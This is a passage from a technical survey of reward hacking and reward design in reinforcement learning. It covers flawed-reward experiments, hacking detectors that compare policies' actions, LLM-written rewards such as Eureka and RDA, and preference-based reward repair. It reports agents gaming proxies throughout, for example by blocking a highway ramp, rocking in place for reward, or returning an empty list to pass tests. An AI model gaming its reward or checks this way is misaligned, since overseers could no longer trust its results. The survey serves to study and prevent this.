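| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |

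In the glucose task, the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures health, while the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy can stay close to the reference policy in every decision, giving only slightly less insulin each time, and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences between the two policies' individual actions gave a best true reward of −73.4, no better than the reference. Penalising differences in the states and actions visited raised it to −47.6. Small errors in steering or torque can build up in the same way, so comparing individual actions is a poor test for hacking in continuous control.

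Whether an agent counts as having hacked its reward also depends on the reference policy. An agent whose driving is worth 8 points has hacked its reward if the reference driver's is worth 10, but not if the reference is a beginner whose driving is worth 5. Using a weak reference policy can therefore leave a serious fault undetected.

### Nine flawed rewards

The glucose, traffic and pandemic tasks came from the study by Pan and colleagues, which tested whether more capable agents hack their rewards more. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four environments. Some gave a term the wrong weight, for example by penalising acceleration too little. Others measured the wrong quantity, such as speed instead of commute time, or measured the right one in too small an area, such as only near where cars merge.

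They trained agents on each flawed reward and evaluated them on the true one, varying mainly the size of the actor and critic networks. The number of parameters ranged over two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment:

| Environment | Actions | Flawed rewards | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Continuous (acceleration) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Blood glucose | Continuous (insulin dose) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
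| COVID response | 3 choices | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 18 choices | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Larger networks usually earned more proxy reward, but with five of the nine flawed rewards they earned less true reward. This drop occurred with four of the five flawed rewards in the two continuous-control environments, and with one of the four elsewhere. The difference doesn't show that continuous actions make hacking more likely, since the tasks and the flaws also differed. The researchers chose the flaws themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary hand-designed rewards fail.

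In Riverraid, one of the harmless cases, better optimisation raised both the flawed reward and the game's score. Agents with larger networks steered the plane better. Apart from those that used the bug, they shot less but survived much longer, which earned them points for passing checkpoints.

### Abrupt changes

In four cases, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions. In the merging task, small networks learned to join the highway while slowing the other cars slightly, but larger networks stopped their cars before the merge.

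Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 drive at 25 metres per second. If it waits, the others drive at 30, and the average speed is 19 × 30 / 20 = 28.5. Blocking the ramp always scores higher under the flawed reward, but the agent has to discover that policy. Once it does, its behaviour changes completely, which may be why the drop is so sudden.

Researchers could not have predicted this from a plot of smaller networks' results. Skalse and colleagues describe a similar surprise with the running robot HalfCheetah, where a better-optimised agent learned a cartwheel that so far exceeded earlier results that it broke the simulator.

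The researchers tested three other kinds of capability, each in one environment:

- **Action resolution:** In the traffic task, they rounded the agent's accelerations to multiples of a fixed step. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell.
- **Training time:** In Riverraid, they rewarded survival and penalised jerky movement too little. Both rewards rose at first, but with more training the true reward fell.
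- **Observation:** In the COVID task, testing more of the population gave the agent better information. The proxy reward showed no clear change, and the true reward fell slightly.

The first result is the most relevant to continuous control. Behaviour that looks acceptable when an engineer tests a reward with coarse steering commands may disappear when the agent gets finer control. The second result makes the count of five failures harder to interpret, because the count includes neither of the flawed Riverraid rewards. The count seems to reflect network size, and a reward that looks harmless as the network grows may still fail with longer training.

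Reward hacking occurred even when the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs each of a policy from early in training and the policy with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was usually lower for the second policy but still clearly positive, even where the true reward had fallen. A correlation measures whether the rewards rise and fall together from run to run, but not whether the average true reward is acceptable. If every run of a policy is bad, the slightly better runs can still score higher on both rewards.

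They also tested whether a detector could spot hacking without seeing the true reward. The detector compared each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, and they measured how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one. Random guessing would score 50%. Across five tasks, three versions of the detector scored between 45% and 89%, and each scored below 60% on at least one task. The glucose result suggests one reason for the low scores, since policies can choose similar actions and still reach very different states.

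### Which reward is the true one?

All these measurements depend heavily on what researchers choose as the true reward, as the glucose task shows. Pan and colleagues trained agents to reduce health risk but treated the cost of treatment as the true reward, taking the view of a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk further but gave more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units.

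Laidlaw and colleagues made health the true reward and used a proxy that strongly favoured low cost. In the earlier experiment, the agent gave more insulin and lowered risk, which might count as a success in theirs. Their glucose result is therefore not a replication of the earlier one, although it uses the same simulator.

The COVID task raises a similar question. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. This policy counts as a failure only because the true reward includes the political damage from restricting people before they can see many infections.

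### Tests since 2022

Laidlaw and colleagues later confirmed part of these findings. In their traffic and pandemic experiments, the flawed rewards reliably led to policies much worse than an ordinary reference policy. But they compared training penalties rather than network sizes, so they did not test whether larger networks are more prone to hacking.

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) corrected the flawed rewards and then trained agents on the corrected versions for longer than usual. Performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually got worse in the glucose task. More training can therefore expose a flaw that a shorter test misses, but it doesn't always do so.

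These studies all reuse the same small group of environments, so they are not independent tests of how common hacking is. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) extends the approach to three standard robot tasks, Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah. The researchers added false sources of reward that imitate faulty sensors or reward tampering. They measured each agent's observed reward separately from its performance on the intended task, and compared each agent with one trained on the true reward. Without that comparison, poor performance on the intended task could mean either that the agent had hacked its reward or that the task was hard to learn. However, the researchers planted these faults themselves, while engineers usually have to find faults they did not expect.

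### Are sparse outcome rewards exempt?

A reward for the final outcome has no intermediate bonuses to collect, and if success ends the episode, the agent can't collect it twice. The other three mechanisms remain possible. The arm that moved the table had a sparse reward, and the drone that forced its rival into a gate had a partly sparse one.

Evolutionary search provides clearer examples. It scores each candidate once, at the end of a trial, then copies the best ones with random changes, so it uses no step-by-step shaping. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures in the 1990s. He scored each creature on its average ground speed over ten seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like movements. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. Sims stopped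 this by letting each body settle before measuring its speed.

In a later experiment, Krcah tried to evolve creatures that jumped. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some creatures evolved a long pole with heavy blocks on top, kicked the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the bottom block high into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times higher than before, but they still hadn't jumped.

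Pass-or-fail rewards can have the same problem as these distance and speed scores. GenProg, which uses evolution to repair software, had to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg passed them by making the program always return an empty list. Although sorting is not a control task, a robot could exploit a poorly written success test in the same way.

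Sparse rewards may also have few reported failures because the agents learned little. An agent that never reaches the goal cannot exploit a flaw in how the goal is measured, and Pan and colleagues often found the worst behaviour in their most capable agents. A fair comparison would therefore need agents of similar ability trained on each kind of reward.

Shihab (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, varied reward properties in a study of 15,247 training episodes across Atari, MuJoCo and other environments. Reward density and closeness to the true objective both affected how often hacking occurred. However, the study counted hacking with automated detectors for six categories, two of which, "proxy optimization" and "objective misalignment", are hard to tell apart. The measured frequency therefore depends partly on how the detectors define hacking.

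## How reward functions are written, tested and repaired

Most of the hand-designed rewards described so far came from the same loop. An engineer writes a formula, trains an agent on it, watches what the agent does, then changes a term or a weight and trains again. Popov and colleagues noticed the flipped brick while designing their reward this way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) calls this process iterative reward design and mentions its nickname, "graduate student descent".

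### Rewards fitted to one set-up

Each change to a reward function needs a new training run, and results vary from run to run, so an engineer can easily keep a change that only seemed to help because of a lucky run. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* says the work is laborious and error-prone even for experts, citing *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). The 2023 paper's subtitle mentions two faults, overfitting and invalid task specifications.

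An overfitted reward works well only with the algorithm and settings the engineer used while writing it. In Jaeger and colleagues' CARLA experiments with PPO, the detailed Roach reward did better than the simpler CaRL reward with small mini-batches but much worse with larger ones. An engineer who tested only small mini-batches would have kept the Roach reward.

A task specification is invalid if the behaviour it ranks highest is not what the designer wants. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute many such errors to people misjudging how small rewards add up over an episode. Checks that compare total rewards for whole episodes, such as the crash-indifference test for driving, can find some of these errors before training.

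### Comparing two rewards

Returns can be used to rank policies under the same reward function, but not to decide which of two reward functions is better. Suppose two engineers write rewards for lifting a block. The first reward gives 1 point for every step the gripper is near the block, and the second gives 10 points once, for lifting it. After training, the first agent hovers over the block for 150 steps and collects 150 points, while the second lifts the block and collects 10. The worse agent has the higher return. The second engineer could reverse the order by multiplying the reward by 100, which wouldn't change the best behaviour.

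The comparison needs a measure of the task objective, which Singh, Lewis and Barto called fitness in 2009. The best reward is then the R that maximises

E[F(A(R))]

where A(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm produces from R, F is that policy's score on the task, and E is the average over training runs. If a trained arm lifts the block in 8 of 10 test episodes, for example, F could be 0.8. The learning algorithm is part of the formula, so a reward that is best for DDPG need not be best for PPO, or for DDPG with twice as much training.

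A fair comparison of rewards requires training several agents on each reward for the same number of steps and scoring them all with the same measure of task performance. Scores from different tasks can't be meaningfully averaged if they use different scales, such as success rates and running speeds. To combine results across such tasks, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares every training run of one method with every run of another on the same task, counts the wins, and converts them into ratings like those used in chess.

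Some checks can be done without training an agent. CARD tests whether a new reward gives recorded successes a higher return than recorded failures. This finds some bad formulas with little computation, but only for behaviour in the recordings. EPIC, a distance measure that Gleave and colleagues published in 2021, compares reward formulas directly, ignoring differences in scale and potential-based shaping. It measures how similar two rewards are, not which is better. In the Gran Turismo experiments of Ma and colleagues, similarity to Sophy's reward hardly predicted how well an agent raced.

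### Rewards written by language models

A language model can take over the engineer's part of the loop. The usual steps are:

1. The researchers give the model a description of the task and information about the simulator, often its source code. They withhold any reward that came with the simulator.
2. The model writes several candidate rewards, usually as short Python functions that add up weighted terms.
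3. Software checks that the candidates run, and sometimes rejects those that look unpromising.
4. A standard algorithm such as PPO or SAC trains a policy on each remaining candidate.
5. The system scores the policies and keeps the best reward, or several good ones.
6. The model receives the chosen program with feedback on its policy and writes new versions.

Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, made this approach well known. It used GPT-4 to write reward functions and tested hundreds of them in parallel simulation. GPT-4 then received numerical feedback on the success rate and on how much each term of the reward contributed as training went on. If the term for reaching an object rose while the term for pressing it stayed flat, GPT-4 could change the pressing term.

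In a reproduction of one round of Eureka, a simulated arm had to press a button. A language model wrote eight reward functions, all of which ran, and PPO trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. Because the same model wrote all eight from the same description, much of Eureka's strength comes from discarding bad candidates.

### The Reward Design Agent

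Eureka's numbers contain little information about how an agent succeeds. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid told to walk up to a package and push it to a target. Trained with Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package there instead.

The RDA system uses GPT-5, which can interpret images as well as text, to split the instruction into subtasks and write a reward term for each. After the policies are trained, GPT-5 analyzes videos of each one, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score and uses the explanations to revise both the subtasks and the reward code. It repeats this for five rounds.

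In one round, the humanoid pushed the box by leaning its torso against it. The model gave the subtask "place both hands on the rear face of the box" a score of 0.5. It then multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by the weaker of the two hand contacts. If the left hand's contact is 0.9 and the right hand's is 0.1, the average is 0.5 but the multiplier is 0.1, so pushing with one hand now earns very little.

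Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks (ManiSkill) and 4 humanoid tasks (HumanoidBench), with three training runs for each task. Success is the benchmark's own measure. Alignment is a rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the behaviour followed the instruction:

| Reward | ManiSkill: alignment | ManiSkill: success | HumanoidBench: alignment | HumanoidBench: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
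| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The hand-written ManiSkill rewards in the table are dense. With a sparse reward for success, agents succeeded only 17% of the time.

The comparison favours RDA in two ways. First, another language model, GPT-4.1, rated alignment from videos, and RDA selects its rewards by a very similar judgement, while Eureka does not. Second, RDA trained 20 policies per run on ManiSkill and 40 on HumanoidBench to find its rewards, whereas the hand-written rewards came with the benchmarks. An engineer who could revise a hand-written reward that often for the same version of SAC would probably have improved on it too.

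RDA's advantage over Eureka seems to come from its video analysis. On two tasks, inserting a charger and delivering a package, Eureka averaged 0.31 for alignment and 0.50 for success. Continuing from the best earlier policy instead of starting afresh raised these only to 0.35 and 0.55. Adding the video analysis raised them to 0.82 and 0.83, and adding subtasks raised success to 1.0. With one candidate reward per round instead of eight, success fell to 0.20.

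RDA still has trouble when an early subtask conflicts with a later one. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from throwing it, much as the arm kept its grip on the Lego brick.

### Bonuses at every step and one-time milestones

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, looked at why such rewards go wrong. They trained PPO on 13 tasks. Nine were grid worlds with discrete moves, such as DoorKey, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The language model Claude Haiku either wrote one reward or revised it up to three times after short test runs. The table gives success rates for some of the grid worlds, averaged over ten runs:

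| Task | No shaping | One attempt | With revisions | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best without shaping. On BlockedUnlockPickup, where the agent has to move a ball before it can use the key, every method failed.

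A common fault was reward flooding, Wang and colleagues' term for bonuses at every step that outweigh the reward for finishing. One DoorKey reward gave 0.02 points for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of attempts. If the goal is worth 1 point and the discount factor γ is 0.99, walking forever is worth 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2 points, so even an agent next to the goal earns more by walking away than by reaching it.

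If an agent can earn each milestone bonus only once per episode, the total bonus is limited however long the episode lasts. For example, with 0.2 points for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, the agent can collect at most 0.45 bonus points. The reward program must keep a record of which milestones the agent has already reached. One-time bonuses can still change the best policy, for instance by rewarding an agent for fetching a key it doesn't need.

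In a DoorKey example that Wang and colleagues followed closely, the first program gave 0.01 points per step for holding the key, and the agent succeeded 29% of the time in the test run. The language model removed this bonus, and success rose to 67%, then to 78% after another revision and 99% in the final training. But the model also added rewards for exploring and changed the size of the milestone rewards, and Wang and colleagues did not run a controlled test in which only the timing of the bonus changed.

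### What the diagnosis contributed

The revisions relied on simple automatic warnings. For example, if the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%, the language model received a warning about reward hacking, along with the old program and a list of common mistakes. The warnings were not always right. In a small test with three runs per setting, removing the reward-hacking warning raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%.

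To find out what had helped, the researchers took parts of the feedback away:

| Feedback to the language model | DoorKey, 8 × 8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Results, list of common mistakes and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Results and list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |

On KeyCorridor, most of the gain came from the general list. Wang and colleagues then put such a list, with a complete description of the simulator's interface, into the prompt for the first attempt, and tested this with three language models on both tasks. These initial instructions replaced much of the debugging. Revision then brought no statistically significant gain in any of the six cases, although with Claude Opus 5 the success rate on KeyCorridor rose from 84.2% to 99.9%.

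The warnings failed on the running robots HalfCheetah and Hopper. These tasks have no success criterion, so the software recorded a success rate of zero, and a normal return of about 2,000 set off the reward-hacking warning in every round. The language model responded by removing useful terms from the reward. New warnings based on whether the return was rising or falling ended the false alarms but did not clearly improve the results. For Hopper, training on the default reward for 1,600 episodes gave a return of 882, while the original revision method gave 525 with the same total number of episodes.

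### The practice in October 2026

Published methods differ in many details, and their inventors usually test them on different tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reimplemented 14 of them in shared software and compared six with equal amounts of policy training. REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards instead of a single best one, performed best overall, and the other five performed about equally well. Later rounds of revision helped less and less, probably because the language models mostly adjusted weights and seldom changed a reward's structure.

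The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

- ranking rewards by success at the task
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model
- showing the model its last four exchanges
- keeping the policy from the point in training where it earned the most reward, instead of the final one

The researchers then improved RDA by trying 24 combinations of simple choices on four tasks. The resulting method came second in the overall ranking, and a version that used the benchmarks' own rewards to select candidates came first. Both kept their places in a ranking that left out the tuning tasks.

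Policies with high scores did not always behave well. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained policies and rated how fully each one completed its task. On Meta-World, a set of tasks for a robot arm, their ratings correlated well with the benchmark's scores (0.78). On HumanoidBench the correlation was only 0.26. Of 67 humanoid policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two simple programs by hand that earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

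In another simulated task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well while pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Force isn't visible on video, so a language model judging from video could easily approve this policy. There were only two raters, but their results also weaken the evidence for RDA. Its advantage in alignment was largest on HumanoidBench, where people had trouble judging success by eye.

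### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Instead of rewriting a faulty formula, an engineer can keep it and learn a correction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call their version of this Preference-Based Reward Repair. It needs a hand-written reward and a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

1. PPO trains a policy on the current reward.
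2. The system records k episodes of this policy and k episodes of the reference policy.
3. A person compares each episode from the first group with each from the second and says which is better, which gives k² answers.
4. A neural network learns a correction g(s, a, s′) from all the answers so far, and the new reward is the hand-written one plus g.

The method assumes that the probability of preferring episode A to episode B is 1 / (1 + e^−(return of A − return of B)). Suppose a traffic policy blocks an on-ramp and gets a return of 30, while the reference policy drives normally and gets 25. The formula gives the normal episode a 0.7% chance of being preferred, but the person prefers it. A correction that lowers the first episode's return by 8, to 22, raises that chance to 95%.

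Adding 8 points to the normal episode would fit the answer equally well, but the network might then reward everything the reference policy does, and the agent would learn to copy that policy. The method therefore penalises corrections to the preferred episode, so the network mainly lowers rewards that were too high. It also penalises corrections to pairs that the hand-written reward already ranked correctly. Both penalties weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows.

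The tests used the traffic, glucose and pandemic tasks, and a grid world in which an agent is supposed to water tomatoes. The flawed reward function in the grid world also rewards the agent for standing at a sprinkler, which makes the tomatoes look watered without watering them.

| Task | Comparisons per round | Comparisons after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 361 | 722 |
| Traffic | 361 | 722 |
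| Glucose | 1,521 | 3,042 |
| Pandemic | 6,241 | 12,482 |

After two rounds, the repaired rewards led to much better policies than rewards learned from scratch with the same number of comparisons, except in the traffic task, where the policies performed equally well. Learning from scratch was also less stable. In the tomato world, after about 1,800 comparisons, it had produced a reward for entering any square with a tomato, and the agent stayed on one such square instead of visiting the others.

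The researchers generated the answers from the true reward, with some random errors, instead of asking people, because collecting thousands of expert judgements would have been too expensive. At 30 seconds each, 722 comparisons would take a person six hours and 12,482 would take 104 hours. The work may be less than this suggests, since the 361 comparisons in a round involve only 38 different episodes, and ranking those 38 would answer all of them. Less reliable answers lowered performance in the tomato world, where the researchers doubled the noise, so that a judgement that had been right 90% of the time was right 75% of the time.

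The reference policy need not be good, since even a random one worked about as well. The hand-written reward must contain some information about the task, because repair failed in the tomato world when the researchers started from a random reward.

Repair can also stop too early. Suppose an agent can take route A, B or C, and the reference policy takes a fourth:

| Route | True value | Hand-written reward |
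|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 3 |
| Reference | 2 | 1 |

The agent first takes A. The person prefers the reference route, so the correction lowers the reward for A, and the agent switches to B. The person prefers B to the reference route, and the reward function already ranks them that way, so nothing changes and the agent never tries C. When the policy stops changing, it may not be the best one, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved that it is at least as good as the reference policy if the answers contain no errors and several other assumptions hold.

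A repaired reward can also be overfitted. In the glucose task, performance declined with longer training, so the researchers advise training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair.

### Shaping that changes during training

A designer can also change the shaping while the agent learns, for example by giving a beginner a bonus for staying upright and withdrawing it later. Potential-based terms allow this under one condition. If the potential depends on the time step t as well as the state, the shaping term is

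γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t)

Over an episode of N steps, the discounted terms still add up to γᴺΦ(s_N, N) − Φ(s₀, 0), so the best policy stays the same if the final potential is 0. This sum holds only if each state has the same potential when the agent leaves as when it arrived. Suppose, without discounting, that the agent gains 10 points on arriving in a state and the program then raises that state's potential to 12. The agent loses 12 points when it leaves, so the terms no longer cancel and it is left with a net loss of 2. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction when they cite Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 work, which covers changing potentials but not arbitrary bonuses that vary over time.

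A replay buffer can break the condition without anyone noticing. If the potential changes during training and the agent stores shaped rewards, the buffer mixes shaping terms from old and new potentials. To avoid this, the agent can store the original reward and calculate the shaping term at each update.

An ordinary bonus can change which policy is best while it is active. If its weight w falls to exactly zero, the original best policy is best again. If training ends before then, even a small remaining weight can matter. With w = 0.01 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a bonus of up to 1 point per step can add up to 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1 point to a return. That is harmless if good and bad policies differ by hundreds of points. But a goal worth 1 point that lies 100 steps away has a discounted value of 0.37, so an agent could do better by collecting the bonus instead of heading for the goal.

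Withdrawing a bonus also makes the critic's predictions wrong. If the agent has been receiving a bonus of 0.5 points per step, the critic has learned to predict about 50 points too many for the reward without it. Withdrawing the bonus gradually spreads this correction over many updates.

Removing the bonus does not guarantee that the agent reaches the best policy, because training continues from whatever behaviour the bonus produced. This can help, as when a robot that has learned to balance goes on to walk. But an agent can also keep a habit after its cause is gone, as with the rally cars that slid along the guard rail and the humanoids that kept running with their legs turned inward.
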